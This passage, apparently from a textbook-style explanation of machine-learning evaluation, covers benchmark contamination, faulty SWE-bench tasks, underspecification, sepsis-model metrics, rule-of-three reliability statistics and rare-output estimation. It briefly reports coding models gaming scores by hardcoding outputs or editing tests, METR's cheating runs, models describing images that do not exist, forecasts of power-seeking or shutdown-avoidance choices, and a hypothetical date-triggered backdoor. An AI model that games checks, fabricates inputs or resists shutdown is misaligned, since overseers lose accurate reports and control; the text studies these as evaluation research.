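They also tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for some of this. On yes-or-no questions, a model with 80% accuracy would keep more than 60% of it by guessing at random. But on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, three models answered 45–50% correctly without images, about twice what random choice among four options would give, even though the benchmark's makers had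 already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

Asking a model to guess is a common way to find questions that need no image, but it appears to miss some. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without comment. When they left it out without comment, models often described an image that did not exist. Asked to read a number plate with no photograph attached, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number. In a hospital, a failed upload could therefore produce a confident diagnosis instead of an error message.

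### Underspecification

Training starts from random numbers and stops at one of many parameter settings that fit the data well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with nearly the same test score. Those models may rely on different features and therefore behave differently when conditions change, but their test scores are too close to justify choosing one over another.

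An epidemic forecast shows how this can happen even when the forecaster has the right equations. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/D

Suppose early case counts grow at a rate of 0.3 a day. An infection rate of 1.3 a day fits perfectly if patients stay infectious for one day, and so does a rate of 0.4 a day if they stay infectious for ten. At the peak, about 3% of the population is infected under the first pair of numbers and about 40% under the second. A medical study of how long patients stay infectious could settle which pair is right, but more case counts from the same early weeks would not.

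To find out whether image models have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, changing only the *random seed*, the number that sets the random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions with severe digital damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings.

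| Test images | ResNet-50 average accuracy | Standard deviation among copies (points) | BiT average accuracy | Standard deviation among copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. On pixelated images their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Distribution shift lowered average accuracy by 56 points, while the spread among copies was a few points, so most of the loss was common to all of them. The copies also differed much less on ObjectNet, the most natural of the changes, than on pixelated images.

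These results are consistent with the stable rankings on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, because the networks compared there differed in accuracy by tens of points, whereas the 50 copies were nearly tied. A score on the old test can separate a good design from a poor one and still be useless for choosing among models with nearly equal scores. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues more generally that, without further assumptions, performance on familiar data is not a reliable basis for selecting a model for unfamiliar data.

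The researchers found the same pattern in a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on those photographs than on the standard test set, although only 287 photographs came from the new camera. Similarly, two of the carmaker's training runs could each produce a pedestrian detector with 97% accuracy, but one of the detectors could do much worse in fog. The engineers would need to test both in fog to find out which one.

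### Contamination and faulty tasks

Test questions are often neither sound nor new to the model, though the discussion so far has assumed both. *Contamination* means that test questions or their answers were in the training data, so a model can repeat a remembered answer. This is hard to avoid when developers train language models on text from across the web and organisers publish their benchmarks there. Asadi and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro without images on two medical and scientific benchmarks, and its accuracy rose when they added only the benchmark's name to the instructions. They take this as a sign that models learn the patterns of particular datasets, and in some cases leaked test questions, during training.

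A faulty task usually marks correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives a model a reported problem in real software to fix, then runs tests on the repaired code. OpenAI created the Verified version to remove impossible tasks from the original. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score rose slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

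OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the leading model was failing about 19%. A large share of the failures that looked like missing ability may therefore have been grading errors. The audited problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% rate should not be applied to the rest of the benchmark.

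The company also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can compound the first fault. Suppose a test accepts only a function with a particular name, which the task description never mentions. A model that remembers the official solution will pass, even though a capable programmer who has not seen it will fail. Differences among the highest scores may then reflect memory more than skill.

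OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used coding benchmark, are also broken. OpenAI has an interest in these audits because its own models compete on both benchmarks, but the organisers of other tests have reported comparable faults in their own work. Epoch AI, a research institute, issued a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The problems are research-level mathematics, and an expert needs a good deal of time to check each one.

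### Gaming the scoring rule

A scoring program can check only certain signs that a task is complete, such as whether a set of tests passes. A system strongly optimised to score well may produce those signs without doing the work. A coding model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or it could edit the test file. Such a system exploits the scoring procedure, whereas one that uses a shortcut exploits a pattern in the questions.

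METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

Neither end of that range directly measures the model's ability. Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, and counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Someone who wants to use the model for long tasks needs to know both how much it can do and how often it cheats, and a single time horizon mixes the two.

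### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long asked whether an intelligence test measures intelligence or only skill at its puzzles. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies the idea to machine learning and writes the argument from a score to a claim as

M(F) ∧ A → I

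Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a list of assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. The conclusion follows only from the measurement and the assumptions together.

Broader claims require more assumptions. The claim that a network will do equally well on more photographs drawn the same way as ImageNet's requires the statistical conditions behind Hoeffding's margin. Extending the claim to other image collections also requires assuming that they resemble ImageNet in the ways that matter. A claim about image classification in general requires the further assumption that ImageNet's thousand categories and scoring rule fairly represent the ability to classify images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* advises researchers to state the claim, list its assumptions, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the claim to what the evidence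 supports.

Many benchmark designers skip some of these steps. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how designers defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks and calculated the scores. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The review counts design weaknesses but does not measure how much each one distorts a score.

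The sepsis studies do provide such a measurement. A model that scores each patient every 15 minutes produces dozens of predictions per stay, so researchers have to decide how to count them. They can count each stay once, often by taking the patient's highest score, or count every prediction separately. Wong, Currey and colleagues found at Emory that version 2 had an AUC of 0.90 by the first method and 0.76 by the second, on the same patients.

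The number of alerts staff have to check to find one case of sepsis depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. If it can develop at any later point in the patient's stay, staff at the four health systems would have to check between four and eight alerts per case. If it has to begin within twelve hours, they would have to check between 21 and 35. The first range is more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the second to one that wants a doctor at the bedside straight away, but the AUC alone is not enough to support either decision.

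### In defence of imperfect tests

Further measurement uncovered all of these faults. Researchers found the fault in ReXVQA by removing the X-rays and checking the score, not by proving a theorem. Benchmarks and the models they test can also improve in response to criticism. Outside tests of Epic's original model showed where it fell short, and version 2 then beat it at all four health systems on every measure the researchers used.

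Some of that lead may come from how the four-site study defined sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, a consensus definition of the disease. The four-site study used the same definition to decide who had sepsis. But version 2 also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The original model's performance dropped on that test, which mattered most to its critics.

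A flawed test can also rank systems correctly. Asadi and colleagues took three benchmarks and removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after the removal. On two of them, the second- and third-place models swapped places, but the new margins were only about five questions out of 428 and ten out of 514, too few to tell the two models apart.

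The filter is flawed because it also removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck. If three models picked at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions, so much of the reduction would have happened even on a perfect benchmark. On a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images restored, below the 20% expected from random choice. The filter may have kept mainly questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn that scores on the filtered sets are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

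This defence is strongest for research, where a misleading score mostly wastes effort and a later test can correct it. In a hospital, the correction may come after years of use. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model came three years after the model's release, and its researchers described it as the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic said more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, three years after its replacement came out.

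### Which causes better tests can remove

Organisers can do most about contamination and faulty tasks. They can write new questions, keep them private and pay experts to check the answers, although outsiders cannot audit private questions. They can reduce gaming by protecting the scoring program better and having people read what the model did, but someone still has to decide how to count a run that involved cheating. To improve construct validity, designers can agree with the eventual users on what to measure before they build the test. Much of the dispute over Epic's model would have been unnecessary if the developer and the hospitals had first agreed on how to define the onset of sepsis.

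Engineers can only partly remove shortcuts and underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a model's behaviour on inputs chosen for a purpose. Engineers can compare accuracy across groups of patients, test on data from a new instrument, or change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes when it should not. These tests can only find problems that somebody thought to check for. The Michigan researchers looked at predictions from before a blood culture because they knew how doctors work. A cue that nobody suspects will stay in both the training data and the test. Passing a stress test may also be an accident of one training run, as *Predicting is not Understanding* points out, so it does not guarantee good behaviour under some other change. Adversarial inputs, which people choose to make a system fail, are even harder to cover with a list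 of examples.

Distribution shift remains even if every other problem is solved, because nobody can collect test cases from the future. Hospitals can reduce the uncertainty by testing a model on their own recent patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues advise, and by repeating the test as patients and equipment change.

Using a system can change the conditions. In the four-site study, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics and the patient also shows signs of organ damage. An alert may prompt those orders, so a patient can meet this definition partly because of the alert, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers compared sepsis rates before and after they introduced version 2 and found no significant change, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely at those four sites. All four had already been using alerts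 from the original model, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a hospital that has never had them.

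## How much testing a very low error rate needs

Even a test with none of these faults can confirm an error rate only if the rate is high enough for errors to occur during the test. Whether that is sufficient depends on how low the error rate must be, which in turn depends on how much harm an error does.

### What a 3% error rate costs

The *expected loss* from using a model is its average loss over many repetitions of the same use:

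expected loss = number of decisions × error rate × cost per error

Suppose an app with a 3% error rate sorts 10,000 photographs into albums. It misplaces 300, and if the owner needs ten seconds to move each one, fixing them takes 50 minutes. Sorting everything by hand at the same speed would take about 28 hours, so the app is worth having.

Suppose that once a day, on average, a car approaches a pedestrian who will be hit unless the detector works. With a 3% miss rate, the car hits about 11 people a year. If a collision costs $5 million on average, the expected loss is about $55 million per car per year. To reduce that loss to $100 a year, the carmaker needs a miss rate of about one in 18 million.

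A false alarm does much less harm than a missed pedestrian, so engineers should calculate the harm from each kind of error separately and add the results. They should also do this for each kind of case. The National Academies note that learning methods tend to reach a low overall error rate by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones. If errors on rare cases also do more harm, multiplying the average error rate by the harm an error would do in the average case understates the total.

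The definition of an error matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a language model's measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to forecast failures in use. Each model answered the same 90 prompts 100 times each. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Which model has the higher expected loss depends on how much each kind of failure harms the operator.

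### When trial and error is enough

Developers improve much consumer software by releasing it, waiting for complaints and fixing what went wrong. This is a sound policy when people notice the failures, each failure does little harm and someone can undo the damage.

If a fault makes one use in a million fail, users will get through about a million uses before the first failure. The developer can then fix the fault, so finding it takes one failure, however rare the fault was. Finding 1,000 faults this way would mean 1,000 misfiled photographs for the photo app, but could mean 1,000 deaths for a car's software.

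If nobody notices the failures, the fault stays in place and the losses grow. Epic's original sepsis model had been on the market for three years before the Michigan study measured how many cases it missed. Losses can also grow when one software update puts the same fault into a million cars, because many of them may fail before the carmaker can respond to the first report.

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, writes that organisations have mostly deployed language models in lower-stakes work. Trial and error suits much of that work, but with enough uses, even very rare failures can happen regularly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that people query these models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion harmful answer should appear about once a day.

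### The rule of three

Where trial and error costs too much, the developer needs evidence of a low failure rate before release. The best possible test result is no failures at all. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

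n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. A detector that made no mistakes on 10,000 images would have a true error rate of at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Langford's simple formula gives a looser limit of 1.2%, because it allows for the most random variation any error rate could produce, and rare errors produce much less. One mistake raises the rule-of-three limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

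For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant average rate, running for t hours without a failure gives an upper limit of about 3/t failures per hour. The table shows how many failure-free hours different limits require.

| Upper limit to show (failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one system | Time with 1,000 systems |
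|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The bottom row is the National Academies' safety baseline, read as a rate per hour. Running more copies shortens the testing time only if the copies meet different conditions. A thousand cars on the same test track in the same weather provide much less evidence than a thousand cars on different roads. If the developer changes the software, the failure-free record strictly applies only to the old version.

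A good system can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 5% chance of running for three billion hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate nearly 60 times lower than that.

### Failures per hour and failures per image

A failure rate per image can look much better than the same system's failure rate per hour. To convert one to the other, engineers need the number of decisions per hour:

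failures per hour = failures per decision × decisions per hour

At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image means 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour, or about one every three years of continuous driving. To reach 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, the detector would need an error rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

This conversion still counts wrong images rather than dangerous events. At ten images a second, a detector that misses a pedestrian for two seconds gets 20 images wrong, but that is one failure. If it misses the pedestrian in a single image and recovers on the next, the error may not change what the car does. Encounters with pedestrians are a more useful unit for the carmaker. Counting encounters also avoids treating near-identical images as independent trials. One camera collects three billion images in under ten years, but these amount to far fewer independent tests.

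### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method can confirm the failure rates that aircraft software needs. They considered both plain testing and models that extrapolate from how quickly failures decline as programmers fix faults.

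Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail in the same hour at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with failures of the other, the joint rate is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli object that engineers would have to show independence by experiment, which takes about as long as testing the combined system directly. The same objection applies to two neural networks trained on similar data. Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agree on which images they get right far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

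Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone should believe after watching a system run for t hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with almost no idea of the failure rate, a standard calculation gives

probability of no failure in the next x hours = t / (t + x)

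After a year without failure, the system has an even chance of running another year without failure and about a one in 114,000 chance of running a billion hours without failure. An engineer who starts with strong evidence of reliability can claim more, but a feasible test adds little to that evidence. The engineer can be confident of a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ after the test only if they were almost as confident before it.

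That earlier confidence could come from a careful development process, good results with similar products or mathematical analysis. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such sources lets an engineer justify a claim of higher reliability, though not 10⁻⁹ for complex software. Neither paper shows that such reliable software is impossible, and a program may well have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ that nobody can demonstrate before release.

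Machine learning makes the problem harder because it removes some alternatives to testing. Formal verification covers so little of what a large network does that the National Academies conclude engineers have to rely on tests. They want these tests to estimate error rates, check coverage of the operating conditions, and look for learning failures such as shortcuts.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

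Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

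A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 11 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate with 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the 100 cars would cover in about two months.

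Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. That distance was therefore too short to show that the cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers do.

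Waymo's driving record is much stronger evidence about injuries. The company's own comparison found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison covers only the places and conditions where Waymo chose to operate. The record also shows how much evidence a fleet can gather once it is in service. But passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the company gathers that evidence, and the cars had to start driving before the record existed.

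### Searching for rare outputs

The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or a failure. Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by searching where failures are likely or by measuring how close each trial came to failing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested both approaches on small language models. Each model reads a text and chooses the most likely next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The task was to estimate how often the model would choose one particular rare token when given texts drawn at random from a known source. To get reference values for comparison, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The rare tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A model would choose a token with probability 10⁻⁹ only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the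 rarest tokens are rough.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different source, chosen to make the rare output common, and then corrects for the choice. If the original source gives an input x the probability p(x) and the new one gives it q(x), each occurrence of the rare output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate = (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that gave the rare output) / (number of inputs tried)

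If the search makes a triggering input a thousand times more likely, finding it counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The method requires exact input probabilities, which are available for an artificial source but not for future user requests. The search must also reach every region that contains failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that building such a search generally requires already knowing where the failures are, which is what the search is supposed to find out.

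*Activation extrapolation* uses the numbers inside the network instead. Wu and Hilton's main version splits the internal state for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines each input's first part with every remainder, so 1,000 real inputs produce a million artificial states, some of which may trigger the token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but it only removes correlation between them, and they can still depend on each other in other ways.

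Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both more accurate than plain random sampling. That ranking depended partly on how they scored the methods. Their scoring rule becomes infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer studying a real failure does not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, which is dangerous if the failure is real. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

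They also introduced a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a set of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly changed copies of them, and repeats. If one-tenth of the states survive each round, the estimated probability after nine rounds is 10⁻⁹.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat activation extrapolation on models with one and four layers and roughly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might therefore prefer it, even though it is less accurate. The new method depends on an assumption about how the internal states are distributed, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to that assumption.

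All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers and from single-token failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, nevertheless argues that looking inside the model is more promising than testing it from outside. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary inputs from earlier years would never trigger the change.

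### Extrapolating from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues worked with full-sized models. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability p of producing a given harmful output, even if it has never done so. Jones and colleagues measure p for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest p in a much larger set.

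They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(fraction of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In the invented example below, the score rises by half a point for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The first two rows come from a test, and the last two are forecasts.

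| Number of queries | Score exceeded by one query in that many | Probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

In this example, a test with 1,000 queries might well produce no harmful output, yet under the forecast a deployment with 100,000 could include a query that produces harmful output about one time in five. Even if the forecast is exactly right, there is about a 63% chance that the worst of the 100,000 queries exceeds that rate.

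Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. On average they were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

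They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The questions were artificial, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act.

The total risk can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Extrapolation can reveal this kind of risk before release, but it assumes that the pattern in the top ten scores continues, which the rule of three doesn't require. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption over at most three orders of magnitude, and only with test queries and later queries from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

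### Making failures easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out when such forecasts go wrong. With the usual settings, fitting a line to the top few scores tends to overestimate the worst case, which is the safer direction. Curvature in the true pattern can increase or reduce that error. The forecast can be far too low if the test queries include none of a rare kind that is much more dangerous than the rest.

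They then trained models to make the forecasts more accurate. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training on 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60. Correcting the forecasts without changing the model, or training it only to leak less, reduced the error by a factor of less than six. The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

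However, a model can become more predictable by getting worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A model can also learn to improve its measured score without becoming safer. Because the score covered only the first token of each answer, Schwarzer and Niekum also checked longer answers from larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers, and the trained model leaked it in none. If the answers count as independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.04% for the trained model's leak rate on those prompts.

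Results on real prompts were more modest. For messages marked as toxic in a collection of chatbot conversations, the standard forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues had seen underestimates only about a third of the time on their own queries, so a developer cannot assume that the method will tend to overestimate the worst case. A gentler form of training reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2.

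Schwarzer and Niekum trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts. They prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sources of prompts can differ by any amount in their worst cases even if they are almost identical by standard statistical measures. A small distribution shift that hardly affects the average can therefore make a forecast of the extremes badly wrong.

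### Tests that do harm

Testing has its own expected loss, because a developer who needs thousands of runs to measure a rare failure risks damage from that failure on every run. Schwarzer and Niekum mention this as a drawback of importance sampling, which works by producing many failures. If the system can act outside the laboratory during a test, it can also harm people who aren't involved in the test. The conditions for trial and error therefore apply to testing too, so testers need to notice failures quickly, limit the damage and be able to undo it.

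Testers can meet those conditions by simulating everything the system can affect. The National Academies say engineers often need simulations anyway, because real data on rare but dangerous situations is hard to collect. But they list the difference between simulation and reality as a cause of distribution shift, so the failure rate could be higher or lower in real use than in simulation.

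## Mathematical bounds on error for unseen data

Testing uses up labelled cases that engineers could have trained on. A *generalisation bound* is a proven upper limit on the true error rate that they can calculate from the training data and the model, with nothing held out. It usually has the form

true error rate ≤ training error + penalty

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, requires a bound on error for unseen data to hold for every distribution and every size of training set, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples. This generality makes the penalty in the bound large. For neural networks the penalty often exceeds 100%, which makes the bound *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative.

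### Why training error needs a penalty

Training error tends to make a model look better than it is, for the same reason that a leaderboard score tends to overstate the winner's performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the algorithm chooses its model after seeing the examples, so a theorem that bounds error on unseen data has to cover every model the algorithm might have chosen.

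Let H be the set of those models and |H| their number. Suppose the algorithm returns one that makes no mistakes on m independent training examples. Call a model bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad model gets each example right with probability below 1 − ε, so

Pr[one given bad model fits all m examples] ≤ (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm)

H contains at most |H| bad models. Adding up their chances gives

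Pr[some bad model fits all m examples] ≤ |H| · e^(−εm)

To keep this probability at or below δ, the engineers need

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, any model in H that fits them all has a true error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If H contains a single model, ln|H| is zero and the formula becomes the rule of three, which requires about 300 examples to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. The ln|H| term increases the number of examples needed when the model is chosen from several after seeing the data.

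A neural network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power 32 million possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. A 1% limit on the network's error for unseen data would therefore require about 2.2 billion examples. If the network makes some mistakes in training, Hoeffding's inequality has to replace the first step, and a margin of one percentage point between training error and error on unseen data requires about 111 billion examples.

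In practice, networks can learn from less data than that. Networks with one or two million parameters classify new CIFAR-10 images well after training on the dataset's 50,000 training images. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives an upper bound of 44,400% on the million-parameter network's error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

### Counting behaviours instead of settings

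Counting parameter settings is crude because many settings give the same answers, and it fails if parameters can be any real number. VC theory, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, instead uses the number of different ways a class of models can label a finite set of examples. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split any three points in a plane that are not in a row in all eight ways, but they can split no four points in all sixteen. Lines therefore have a VC dimension of 3, although there are infinitely many of them. For yes-or-no classification, a class can be learned under every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

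VC bounds are less helpful for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of parameters, so the bound is vacuous until the examples outnumber the parameters. The MNIST digits dataset has 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so a fully connected first layer of just 72 units has more weights than there are training images.

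*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. A coin toss labels each input, and the model in the class that best matches those labels is scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The complexity is the average of this score over all possible tosses. It can be small when the class can label the inputs in only a few ways, but a class that can fit any random labels has complexity 1 and gets a vacuous bound.

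### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with one of the ten classes at random, then trained without changing the network or the training settings. The results below come from runs with no added measures against overfitting.

| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
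|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.6 million parameters) | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (1.4 million parameters) | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers (1.7 million parameters) | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random ImageNet labels across a thousand classes. Networks also fitted training sets whose images were random noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, a small fraction of the number in these networks.

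The experiment shows that a whole family of theorems cannot explain why networks work, though it contradicts none of them. A bound based only on the network's capacity gives the same penalty for both Inception runs, since the network is the same. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 points, so the bound must also allow a gap of at least 90 points with the true labels, where the actual gap is 14. The same problem affects *uniform stability*, which measures how much a training algorithm's output can change when one example changes. It is a property of the algorithm, so it does not depend on whether the labels are real.

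Switching off both random cropping of the images and *weight decay*, which penalises large parameters, only lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.1% to 85.8%. This counts against the reply that *regularisation*, any measure that discourages overfitting, keeps the network simple. Weight decay did stop AlexNet from fitting random labels, but Inception and the plain network still fitted them. The random-label experiment also counts against the reply that training only reaches a small, simple part of H. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if the models within reach were all simple, none of them could fit random labels, and training error would have stayed high.

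### Good classifiers with bad datasets

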